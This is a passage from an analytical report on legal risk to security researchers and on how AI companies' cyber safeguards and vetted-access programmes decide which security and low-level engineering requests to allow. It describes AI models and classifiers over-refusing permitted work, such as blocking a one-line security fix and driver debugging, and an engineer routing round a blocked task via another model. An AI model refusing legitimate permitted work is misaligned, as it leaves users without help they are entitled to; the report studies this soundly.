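Affiliation may not explain the whole difference. Each group had only two people, so the companies could have been reacting to individual reputations. The academics also happened to write to more companies with a public policy for handling reports of flaws (15 of 33, against 3 of the other group's 20), and such companies seemed more willing to agree. Even so, the experiment shows that asking first is not a dependable way for an outsider to get authorisation, since more than two-thirds of the companies in the analysis did not give it.

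The same team surveyed people who had posted to public mailing lists about vulnerabilities. They invited 1,369 and ended up with 110 usable answers, about 8%. Of those 110:

- 49% had at some time feared legal action over their research. About half of these, or roughly a quarter of all respondents, had changed or dropped a project because of it.
- 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target.
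- 22% had received a legal threat.
- Two people had been defendants in court.

The researchers hid the question about avoided targets among four others on ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of computing equipment. People were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal question as with the others. Comparing legal worries with the same people's other complaints is a useful precaution, but it can't correct for who chose to answer. The 22% who reported a threat were 24 people, and if nobody else on the invitation list had ever received one, the true share would be below 2%. One respondent wrote that they had kept a vulnerability to themselves for a decade.

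The second study, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, comes from a working group that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, set up to examine how people report flaws. It surveyed 414 researchers in 2016, just over half of them in the United States. Sixty per cent selected fear of legal threats as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw. The summary describes this as a reason they might not work with a manufacturer, which somewhat overstates the result, because the question asked only what worries came to mind.

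In the same survey, 92% said they usually reported flaws to the manufacturer or a coordinating body, and only 4% usually told nobody. The working group concluded that fear did not always stop people from reporting, though it might change how they disclose. More than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because a deadline for a response had passed. The survey has the same weakness as the first one. The group promoted it through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected it to attract people who already had experience of reporting flaws. Someone who had given up security research for fear of a lawsuit would probably never have seen it.

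Newer surveys have not solved this problem. *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports on an openly advertised survey about threats, which received 112 responses, 90 of them from researchers. Of the researchers, 52% reported legal threats, more than double the 2017 figure. But an advertisement about threats attracts people who have received them, so the increase does not show that threats have doubled. The report also says that 69% of all respondents had received a legal threat. This appears to be the share of the 86 people who had received any kind of threat, including from criminals, and is equivalent to 53% of the full sample. After a legal threat, 63% did not withdraw or change their work.

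Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. They chose researchers who had faced legal risk, so the study cannot show how common it is. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that some researchers abandoned projects or whole areas of research, while others found flaws and told nobody. One who did this was then offered a large sum for their collection of flaws and their silence, and said they turned it down. Anyone else who finds a flaw kept secret for legal reasons can still exploit it, so the law can leave users less safe.

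The interviewees mentioned contract law more often than the CFAA, the DMCA or the Computer Misuse Act. This limits what criminal law reform can achieve. Product licences and terms of service often forbid testing, and a company can threaten to sue over them even when no prosecutor would take an interest. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers lost time and money because of such threats, even if the company had a weak case and never went to court. The interviewees also doubted that recent improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

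One study avoids self-selection by observing what people did. NUS Computing's *The Chilling Effect of Anti-Hacking Laws* (2026) summarises research by Wang Qiuhong, Ruibin Geng and Seung Hyun Kim, first published in 2023. They collected more than 250,000 discussion threads from three hacking forums between 2007 and 2011. Two of the forums were in a country where a law against intrusion programs took effect in 2009, and the law did not apply to the third. Until then, lawful discussion of security had risen and fallen together on all three forums. Afterwards it fell on the two affected forums and stayed down for two years.

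The raw decline was 27% to 34% steeper on the affected forums. The estimated effect was a fraction of 1% when averaged over all users, including the many who seldom wrote about security, and around 1% among people who had contributed before the law. Newcomers and occasional posters cut back most, while experienced members changed little. Those who kept posting began to write more like professional security companies, perhaps to make their intentions look respectable. The law concerned tools rather than access, and posting on a forum is different from doing research, but the result suggests that surveys of established researchers could miss the people most easily deterred.

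The evidence shows that legal risk stops some worthwhile research, but it doesn't reliably show how much. The only measurement without self-selection found a small average effect.

### The case for narrow exemptions

Prosecutors have reason to be wary of a broad exemption, because anyone caught inside a system can claim to have been testing it. If the law protected everyone who said they were doing research, prosecutors would have little evidence to disprove the claim when an intruder was caught after copying a customer database but before demanding a ransom. The conditions on harm, necessity and prompt reporting make a false claim harder to sustain, because an intruder who copied 100,000 records, for example, can't easily explain why the test required more than one.

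The Justice Department bases its policy on the right of owners and users to keep their systems private, accurate and available. It rejects the idea that weak security implies permission, since intruders usually succeed because the defences failed. An honest test can also do damage. A scan that is harmless on a laptop might crash an old machine in a hospital, whose staff would have had no chance to prepare. Prosecutors can take such differences into account when they decide case by case whether to decline charges, but researchers learn how a prosecutor views their case only after they have taken the risk.

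Software companies have argued that a wider exemption is unnecessary. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group quoted by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, told the Copyright Office that there was little evidence of researchers declining to do good-faith testing because of the DMCA. That was a fair point at the time, and later surveys supply only part of the missing evidence. The group also wrote that "almost all" software companies already had careful processes for working with researchers. This does not fit the experiment, in which 18 of the 53 companies analysed had a public policy for reports of flaws, although makers of consumer gadgets may be less prepared than large software companies.

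Companies have better reasons for wanting control over tests of their live services. A stranger's test may expose customers' data, and staff who notice it can't tell whether to call the police. Several of the companies that gave permission asked the researchers to stay out of other people's accounts and avoid disrupting the service, which any careful researcher would accept. The demands for editorial control are harder to justify as security measures, because a company can be given time to repair a flaw before it is made public without controlling what the researchers publish.

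These arguments are much weaker when researchers test their own devices. No one else's data is involved, and a failed test damages only the researcher's own device. The risk to others begins when the findings are published, and a company can address it by agreeing on a disclosure date with the researcher. The US copyright exemption already makes this distinction. It lets people test a lawfully acquired device without asking the manufacturer, which covers most firmware and driver research.

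## Does verifying who is asking solve the problem?

Most legal definitions of good faith depend on what a researcher did, which a prosecutor can examine afterwards, but an AI company has to decide whether to help before the researcher has acted. A claim of permission in the request is little help, because an attacker can make the same claim. In the competition study, the models refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often than requests that did not. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run access programmes that loosen cyber safeguards for users whose identity and work the companies have checked.

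OpenAI began its programme in February 2026. It explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone patching a product or from someone planning to attack it. Knowing the user's name can change how likely the harmful reading is, though it doesn't make the request's wording clearer.

In the earlier invented example, one request in 1,000 was harmful, and the classifier blocked about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one it caught. Suppose that among vetted users only one request in 100,000 is harmful. The same classifier would then block about 2,100 harmless requests for every harmful one it caught, and the company could reasonably switch much of it off for this group. This reasoning fails if attackers pass the vetting or steal the accounts of people who did, which is presumably why both companies also set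 rules for passwords, keys and devices.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". It replaced a single level of looser access with three tiers. The details in the table come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants.

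| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
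| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

For independent researchers, the most important rule is that individuals can get only Defense Access. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. Anthropic gives no reason for this, but an organisation can run background checks and control its staff's devices, and it usually has more to lose if someone misuses the account.

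The boundary between the two tiers is unclear in practice. Defense Access includes validating a vulnerability, or confirming that a suspected flaw is real, but Anthropic doesn't define where validation ends. The usual way to validate a flaw is to write a small program that triggers it, and such a program can be the first half of an exploit.

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. They must also use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replace any API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team applicants already need phishing-resistant authentication, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network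 traffic and background checks.

Anthropic also stores the data of everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse, except for organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but has not yet made this generally available.

Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, as well as bug bounty research that people do for themselves within a bounty's rules. A company that wants to use its access to do security work for customers must apply again for each service it sells, and Anthropic may remove it from the programme if it starts without permission.

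Every tier prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and extortion. This list is shorter than the one Anthropic used before October. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (Anthropic, 2026), an email that one recipient posted in September, said that command-and-control servers would remain blocked even for approved users. The new list doesn't mention these servers, which teams that imitate known attackers often need. Some techniques that Anthropic listed as prohibited in July are therefore probably now available to vetted teams, but the company hasn't published which. A company that wants to pack its own product can't tell from the published rules whether any tier would help.

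The tiers may also have made some mistaken blocks look intentional. Anthropic's July policy lists malware reverse engineering as benign. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the general models, and advised professionals to apply if their work was being blocked. Analysts may now need to submit identity documents to do work that the policy lists as benign.

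### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 early participants in OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Access. Eight were banks or other financial companies, and most of the rest were technology or security firms. OpenAI said that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

In August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and includes models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity.

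The tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
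| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test because it removes only the separate safeguards around the model, and the model itself still refuses. OpenAI trained another model to change that. Verification can therefore fail to help even a trusted user if it loosens a layer that wasn't causing the refusal. The test contained only high-risk requests, and OpenAI gave no such figures for malware analysis or incident response, where Blue may help much more.

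Blue also doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, according to the current help page from OpenAI.

| Models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
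| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI offered it to them in August and a few still have it as an exception. An independent researcher who uses OpenAI's models therefore has to choose between looser safeguards and the newest model. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, so its users don't have to make this choice.

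Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey stored on a phone is not enough, and OpenAI may withdraw approval if the account no longer has a qualifying key.

Approved users can still run into classifier blocks, delays, fallbacks and refusals by the model itself, and API users may see the error "cyber_policy". OpenAI gives several possible reasons, including that a request looked offensive or was too ambiguous to complete safely. The looser safeguards are also off by default, so an approved user may have forgotten to switch them on. Anthropic's business customers can have the same problem if an administrator hasn't assigned access to the right people.

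### Four applicants

The published rules treat four kinds of applicant very differently. Both companies review each case, so matching the rules doesn't guarantee approval.

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, and large banks fit the published rules well. To apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a bank could show the cybersecurity section of its annual report and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also name the team's leader and provide one sign of skill, such as staff with recognised certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. If the bank counts as critical infrastructure, it must add its listing in a sector registry. If it qualified for Defense Access, it would get that while Anthropic reviewed the rest.

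The team could then develop exploits and test the bank's own applications. It would need Specialized Access to test the infrastructure that moves money between banks. The team couldn't use Claude under any tier to test whether the bank's website stays up when flooded with traffic, because Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks even against one's own systems. At OpenAI, the bank could apply for Daybreak Red, and separately for GPT-6 Cyber.

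Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs in a security firm's own name, including a testing accreditation or recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. A firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, recent evidence of client work and at least two testers with offensive security certificates. A two-person firm meets the last condition only if both partners have a certificate, and no longer meets it if one leaves.

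Red Team Access alone would let the firm attack only its own systems, not the ones its clients pay it to test. It would also need approval as a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic aims to decide managed-service applications in about a week. If the firm waits for one decision before applying for the next, it should allow at least three weeks, and probably more while Red Team reviews are running late. It therefore can't rely on the programme for a test that starts the week after a contract is signed.

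OpenAI publishes no comparable checklist for Red. It lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids "customer-facing workflows". A paid test seems to fit the first rule and might break the second, so the firm should get a clear answer before it starts.

An independent researcher with no published vulnerability could get Defense Access from Anthropic. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity document and a description of their work, but they don't need a CVE credit, a certificate or an employer. The researcher could then use Claude to analyse malware and check whether a suspected flaw is real, but not to develop a full exploit.

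Starting a company might help a more established researcher. A one-person company with a recent CVE credit in its own name appears to meet Anthropic's evidence rule for security firms, though it would still need the required security controls. A newcomer has no such credit, and the alternative route requires two certified testers. Access is therefore hardest to get for people still trying to establish a record. They can publish a flaw without writing a full exploit, but a manufacturer may be slower to accept a report that doesn't demonstrate the harm.

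At OpenAI the researcher could apply for Daybreak Blue. They would have to buy a security key and would get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. If the results of OpenAI's August test still hold, the models would continue to refuse nearly all advanced requests.

Suppose a kernel developer writes drivers for a company that makes industrial cameras and doesn't think of the work as security. Claude keeps blocking the developer's questions about a hook that crashes the kernel. Anthropic's policy already allows this work, so the developer should report the block.

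Applying might still reduce the blocks. Anthropic suggests Defense Access for developers who do "security-adjacent" work, and the program also admits open-source maintainers. But applicants are asked to describe their security work, and writing camera drivers is an odd fit. Only an owner or administrator can apply for a company, and that person would have to accept data retention and the security rules to fix what looks from the outside like a bug in a programming tool.

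Daybreak Blue suits the developer even less, because OpenAI limits it to authorised defensive cybersecurity work and may ask which defensive tasks the applicant plans to do. Neither company has published a test of how much its programme reduces blocks on driver or firmware work.

The developer could also need more access than Defense provides. A program that tests the fix for a kernel flaw may count as exploit development, as in the earlier hypervisor example, and the camera company has no red team to apply for the additional access.

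### Handing over documents and waiting

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 19 November 2026), an Estonian engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work before the fix was finished. Claude had also blocked the engineer's earlier attempts to learn whether attackers could adapt published attack code to target the engineer's services.

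The engineer rejected the access programme because it meant waiting several working days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union, demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The current target for Defense Access is two days, though Anthropic gave a target of seven business days earlier in October. Organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it, so the complaint about data is only partly right. The complaint about needing approval at all is harder to answer, because patching known issues isn't supposed to require special access. One possible explanation is that the request had moved from fixing the flaw to proving that an attacker could use it, which a careful engineer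 does as part of the repair.

The engineer also points out that criminals don't ask for approval and can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That is a good argument against blocking anything those models do well. It is weaker for tasks that only the strongest hosted models can do, because a criminal has to get past the safeguards or the vetting to use them.

Other users had little trouble. Van de Meer (2026), who writes a German technology blog, describes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* how a classifier interrupted a session with Claude Opus 5.5. He applied to the programme and got access the same day. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about application security, published a similar account of a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved in the afternoon. Both applied under the older programme, which had a single level of access.

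In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic verified them instantly but OpenAI would not. They had passed the document check by Persona, an identity verification company, but OpenAI's site still showed a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. They tried four or five times. A colleague on the same team was verified after several attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected a software fault, perhaps because they had first applied as an organisation by mistake.

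OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Blue users. It invited them to reapply but did not promise to restore their access.

Anthropic uses Persona too. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it verifies identity to prevent abuse and meet its legal obligations, and that it doesn't train models on the documents. These promises limit what Anthropic does with the data, but the data could still leak, which was the engineer's worry.

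A tool with restricted output can give people some of the benefit without checking each of them. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that a tool which returns only a list of flaws or a suggested patch is much safer. Its Claude Security product works this way for customers on its Enterprise plan. Such a tool could have found the Estonian engineer's flaw and suggested a fix. But users carry out the fix in Claude Code with whatever models they already have, so the same safeguards might have stopped the work at the same point. A fixed tool is also poorly suited to new low-level work, where programmers often need to ask questions the tool wasn't designed to answer.

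### When the answer is no

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this mainly to those with new circumstances or stronger evidence. Applicants get several attempts at the identity check and can contact the company if they still fail. Anthropic describes no separate way to appeal a decision that an applicant's work doesn't qualify.

OpenAI offers less recourse. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In the forum thread, a staff member wrote that the programme allowed no retries or appeals, but the current rules let people try again if the system offers another attempt. An honest applicant whom OpenAI mistakes for someone else may never learn what to correct.

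Anthropic's published general grounds for refusing an organisation include work that isn't mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, and laws that might let a government force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A firm doing lawful, authorised work can therefore still be refused because of where it is or who its clients are.

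Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, because two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A testing firm that waits a month for approval may lose clients to a competitor that already has it. The companies have good reason to be careful with models that can build working exploits, and refusing somebody a stronger tool is not the same as punishing them. But mistaken refusals do more harm as defenders come to depend on these models.

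Neither company's published material on its programme includes an approval rate, the results of repeat applications or an outside review of its decisions. The individual accounts can't provide this information. Useful figures would separate individuals from organisations and small firms from large ones. They would also need to count people who gave up on applying when they saw the requirements, as the Estonian engineer did.

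## What could tell new low-level engineering from attack tooling?

Access programmes help only people who apply and qualify. For everyone else, an AI company has to judge the request itself and whatever surrounds it. Published policies and studies name seven kinds of evidence it could use:

- the topic and wording
- the output requested
- how far the answer goes beyond what other tools give
- how common the request is among legitimate users
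- the stated purpose
- who owns the target, and what else is in the session
- harm already under way

Researchers have tested only some of these, and not on drivers or firmware, so the evidence about unusual engineering is mostly indirect.

### Irregular's framework

In its 2024 article, Irregular proposed judging a security request by how harmful it looks, how much expertise it involves, the user's history and the timing. It also pointed out that a company can allow a request but monitor the user, allow it after some verification, or refuse it and keep monitoring.

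Linder and colleagues published a more formal framework in 2026. Security practitioners wrote sample requests, from harmless to plainly malicious, and rated them on trial scales while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. For each pair they found, they redefined a scale or added a new one. When they could find no more obvious counterexamples, they had five scales.

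| Scale | What it estimates | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work the answer would do | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | Likelihood and severity of harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | Security expertise that the answer shows | Novice; expert with ten or more years' experience |
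| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users would ask for this | Almost never; routinely |

An attacker gains most from an answer that does much of the attacker's work, would take rare skill to produce and leads to serious harm. The researchers estimate the value to defenders from the benefit of one answer and how often legitimate users would want it. Complexity also raises the value to defenders, because an expert-level answer lets less experienced defenders do work they could not do alone.

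In one worked example, practitioners rated a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the recent logs. They judged that the answer would contribute meaningfully to an attack, with moderate risk and fairly low complexity. They saw limited defensive benefit and thought legitimate users would seldom make such a request.

The framework sets no thresholds because companies differ in how much risk they accept, but the paper gives three example policies. The strictest uses only two scales and allows a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that it would block many useful defensive requests. Taken literally, it would also block most ordinary engineering, because the benefit scale counts only improvements to security. The researchers rate converting image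 files between formats as "negligible" on that scale, and a new camera driver would presumably get the same rating. A company would have to set aside requests unrelated to security before applying the policy, and that sorting is hardest for low-level work.

The researchers present the scales as organised expert judgement, not measurement. They did not test how many lawful requests any of the three policies would block, and they leave automatic rating of requests to others. Even experienced raters disagreed about how much skill one sample task required.

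### Topic and wording

Anthropic's cyber classifiers use topic as a first filter, but topic works badly as a final test. In the competition study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused requests with attack-related words far more often than other requests. Every request came from an authorised event, so the extra refusals stopped no attackers.

Developers' reports about Fable 5 suggest that wording can matter more than the task. According to it-daily, the affected work includes code that refers to Win32, the standard set of functions programs use to interact with Windows. In one case, the system would scan source code for unused lines only after switching to an older model. Looking for unused lines is routine maintenance, so the code or its comments probably triggered the switch.

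Judging requests by their wording is especially unfair to programmers doing unusual engineering. They can't ask about a kernel hook without describing one, and most text about kernel hooks may well come from people who study or write malware.

### What more detailed rules achieved in biology

A company can keep topic as a signal but define it more precisely, as Anthropic did for biology. It deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In the small June test that seconds0 published, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including all of the high-school biology but only 73% of the virology. Virology is much closer to the danger, so the classifiers were responding far more to subject than to risk at that stage.

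Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the rewrite that followed in August. The company revised the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate safeguarded from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then wrote new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The change mainly helped people with everyday medical or educational questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and health workers with clinical questions.

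This is good evidence that better specification helps, but the rewrite was not the only change. Anthropic's diagram shows the blocking boundary moving, so the classifier now allows some requests that the company had previously blocked as a safety margin. A large reduction was also easier to achieve because blocking had been nearly total. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't say how many it misses.

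In August, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic has since opened a separate verification programme for life scientists. Detailed exceptions worked for questions that many people ask and a rule-writer can easily picture, and debugging a common driver is probably similar. Building a new kind of hypervisor is closer to the professional research, because nobody can write an exception for a project they have not thought of.

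Cybersecurity may have room for a similar improvement. Anthropic charges Opus 5 and 5.5 users for some blocked requests in the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest in September 2026, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

### The output requested

Linder and colleagues show how the requested output can change a rating while the topic stays the same. All four of their examples start from a private codebase:

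- Finding syntax errors and unused imports contributes nothing to an attack.
- Looking for common web vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution.
- Also writing exploits for those vulnerabilities makes a meaningful one.
- Finding targets on the internet and running the exploits against them is nearly a complete attack.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes finding a vulnerability, which it may allow, from generating an exploit for it, which it blocks. Linder and colleagues suggest that a company could also distinguish explaining or writing something for a user from carrying it out on the user's behalf.

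They report only minor disagreement among their experts about how much a request would contribute to an attack, but give no figures. If that holds more widely, people can judge this signal more consistently than most of the others. It also has no built-in bias against rare work, because explaining how an obscure chip starts up contributes as little to an attack as explaining how Windows does.

But the signal is more useful to people who analyse software than to people who build it. Driver developers and rootkit authors both want working code. When an answer could serve several purposes, Linder and colleagues tell raters to rate it by its highest contribution across all reasonable lines of attack. Code that intercepts kernel calls might be the core of a monitoring tool or a rootkit, so under this rule it gets the rootkit's rating.

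### How much the answer adds

Security specialists call the extra ability that an attacker gains from an answer "uplift". Anthropic used uplift in July 2026 to separate low-risk from high-risk searches for vulnerabilities. Linder and colleagues approximate it with technical complexity, reasoning that a user could find simple answers with a search engine.

Uplift can be measured after a model has answered. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon researchers' findings in June, it also checked the one case in which Fable 5 had written code demonstrating a flaw. All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, which is strong evidence of low uplift. But the review took about two weeks, and a classifier has to run before the user gets an answer, so it can only estimate what other models would do.

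The guess is likely to go against original work. An engineer often turns to the strongest model because the others have failed, which is what high uplift means. Linder and colleagues describe their top level of complexity partly in terms of innovative thinking and advanced tools, but a request at that level is not automatically refused in their framework. Two of their three example policies allow a common, expert-level request of medium risk if it offers significant defensive benefit, and only one allows it if the benefit is moderate.

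Irregular recommends asking for some form of verification above a certain level of complexity. It argues that most people who need expert-level help work for known organisations that can prove who they are. That describes a bank's security team well, but not the volunteers who maintain a hardware-monitoring tool.

### How common the request is

Linder and colleagues give two reasons for considering how common a request is. Refusing an uncommon request inconveniences fewer people, and malicious requests are often unusual. They call low frequency a "weak signal" of bad intent and warn that it is not enough by itself, since many legitimate tasks are also rare.

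Even so, their examples show that rarity alone can change a decision. Two of the combinations of ratings they list match on four scales (a meaningful contribution to an attack, medium risk, modest complexity and significant defensive benefit) and differ only in how common the request is. The stricter of their two five-scale policies allows the "quite common" request and refuses the "quite uncommon" one. It still allows an uncommon request to review a company's domain-name settings, because the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Rarity therefore counts most against work that already resembles an attack, as much low-level engineering does.

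Another of the researchers' comparisons involves a task close to firmware development. One user asks how to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts, and another asks for all the ways to run a script when someone logs in to Windows. Older classifications of attack techniques put both requests in the same class, but the researchers rate them differently.

| | Cisco device | Windows |
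|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Low |
| Complexity | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Frequency among legitimate users | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

Their reasons are sensible, since network devices are worse at detecting intruders and fewer people have a lawful reason to run their own software on them. But all three differences count against an engineer whose job is to write software for these devices, and the benefit scale doesn't count making a product work as a benefit.

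Both reasons for using frequency count against a first-of-its-kind project, because few users would miss the answer and the project looks anomalous. Linder and colleagues add that the scale could measure how far a request departs from best practice, which a new technique doesn't have yet.

Antivirus reputation systems and British law put small or new projects at a similar disadvantage, but each has a partial remedy. Antivirus companies count how many computers have a file, and the count rises if more people install the program. The Crown Prosecution Service considers whether people widely use a tool for legitimate purposes, but a lack of such use is not enough to convict anyone, because the prosecution must also prove the person's state of mind. The experts in Linder and colleagues' study estimated frequency from their own careers. The researchers call this highly subjective and think the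 ratings should come from collected data instead. Such data would not help a project that does not exist yet, and a developer may be asking the model to help create one.

A company also needs to know how often attackers make a request, in addition to how often legitimate users do. Suppose 100,000 legitimate users and 1,000 attackers make a common request in a year, while 200 legitimate users and one attacker make a rare one. The rare request is 500 times less common among legitimate users, but about half as likely to come from an attacker (0.5% against 1%). Linder and colleagues mention the ratio of offensive to defensive use as a possible extension and accept that it may matter more than defensive frequency alone.

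Refusing rare requests can also affect many people in total, even if few people make each kind of request. If there are 1,000 kinds of rare project with ten users each, refusing them all affects as many people as refusing one task that 10,000 people share. A company that looked at each kind separately would see only small losses.

The frequency scale refers to "very similar" requests, but the researchers leave the meaning of that phrase to future work. A question about a crashing hook in a camera driver is common if it is classed as debugging, but perhaps unique if it is classed as a question about hooks in that driver. The scale also combines how many people do something with how often each person does it. The researchers rate installing a certificate that lets a company inspect encrypted traffic as "quite uncommon", because an administrator does it once at setup and again at renewal. By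 that standard, burning an eFuse, which an engineer can do only once per fuse, would also look rare, even if every manufacturer of secure devices does it.

### What the user says

Linder and colleagues ignore a user's stated purpose because a company can't reliably work out the user's real intention from the request. Campbell and colleagues instead want models to reason about intent and authorisation, and suggest training them on past mistaken refusals and longer conversations. The positions are closer than they look because Campbell and colleagues mean authorisation that organisations record and can audit, not a user's claim in a request.

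Mentioning permission did not help in the competition study, but that result only shows how those 2024 models behaved, so a stated purpose may still be informative.

A stated malicious purpose is probably stronger evidence than a stated lawful one, because anyone can claim a lawful purpose but few honest users announce that they intend to commit a crime. Refusing someone who does announce this is reasonable even if the same request would otherwise be acceptable. In the pair of requests that Linder and colleagues sent to three models, the refused version appears to have opened with an explicitly malicious purpose.

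A refusal policy that ignores purpose altogether disadvantages people with unusual projects. The code for intercepting a kernel call may be nearly identical in a monitoring tool and a rootkit, so the requester's explanation may be the only part of the request that differs.

### Who owns the target, and what came before

Asking whether people own the system they are working on is a fair test for rare engineering, because the answer does not depend on how many others do the same work. Anthropic uses this test in its access programme, which lets approved users run the models over their own code. The company's rule for Opus 5, which allows scanning of source code but not compiled programs, is a rough substitute for ownership. The US copyright exemption for security research also gives people more freedom with devices they have lawfully acquired. A classifier has less evidence of ownership than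 a court or a reviewer, because users can write "my router" about a router they don't own.

A user's history can provide some of the context that a single request lacks. Irregular contrasts a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques with a long-term user who has an established record of defensive research. Anthropic says it is starting to factor "a range of account trust signals" into the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 to reduce false positives, but it does not list the signals or report how well they work. Such signals might help an engineer who has asked driver questions on one account for years, but they would not help a student starting a first kernel project.

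yurukusa infers from users' reports that the classifiers become more sensitive as security-related terms build up in a session, so that after a long discussion of secure boot and eFuses, even "flash the remaining boards" can trigger a block. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If yurukusa is right, the context that would show a human reader a normal production job makes the classifier more likely to block the request.

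Linder and colleagues' framework omits session history, which they count as a limitation because several requests that each contribute little to an attack can together contribute a lot. A company therefore has good reason to look at the whole session. Nobody has published a test of whether doing so also reduces refusals of legitimate engineers.

### Harm already under way

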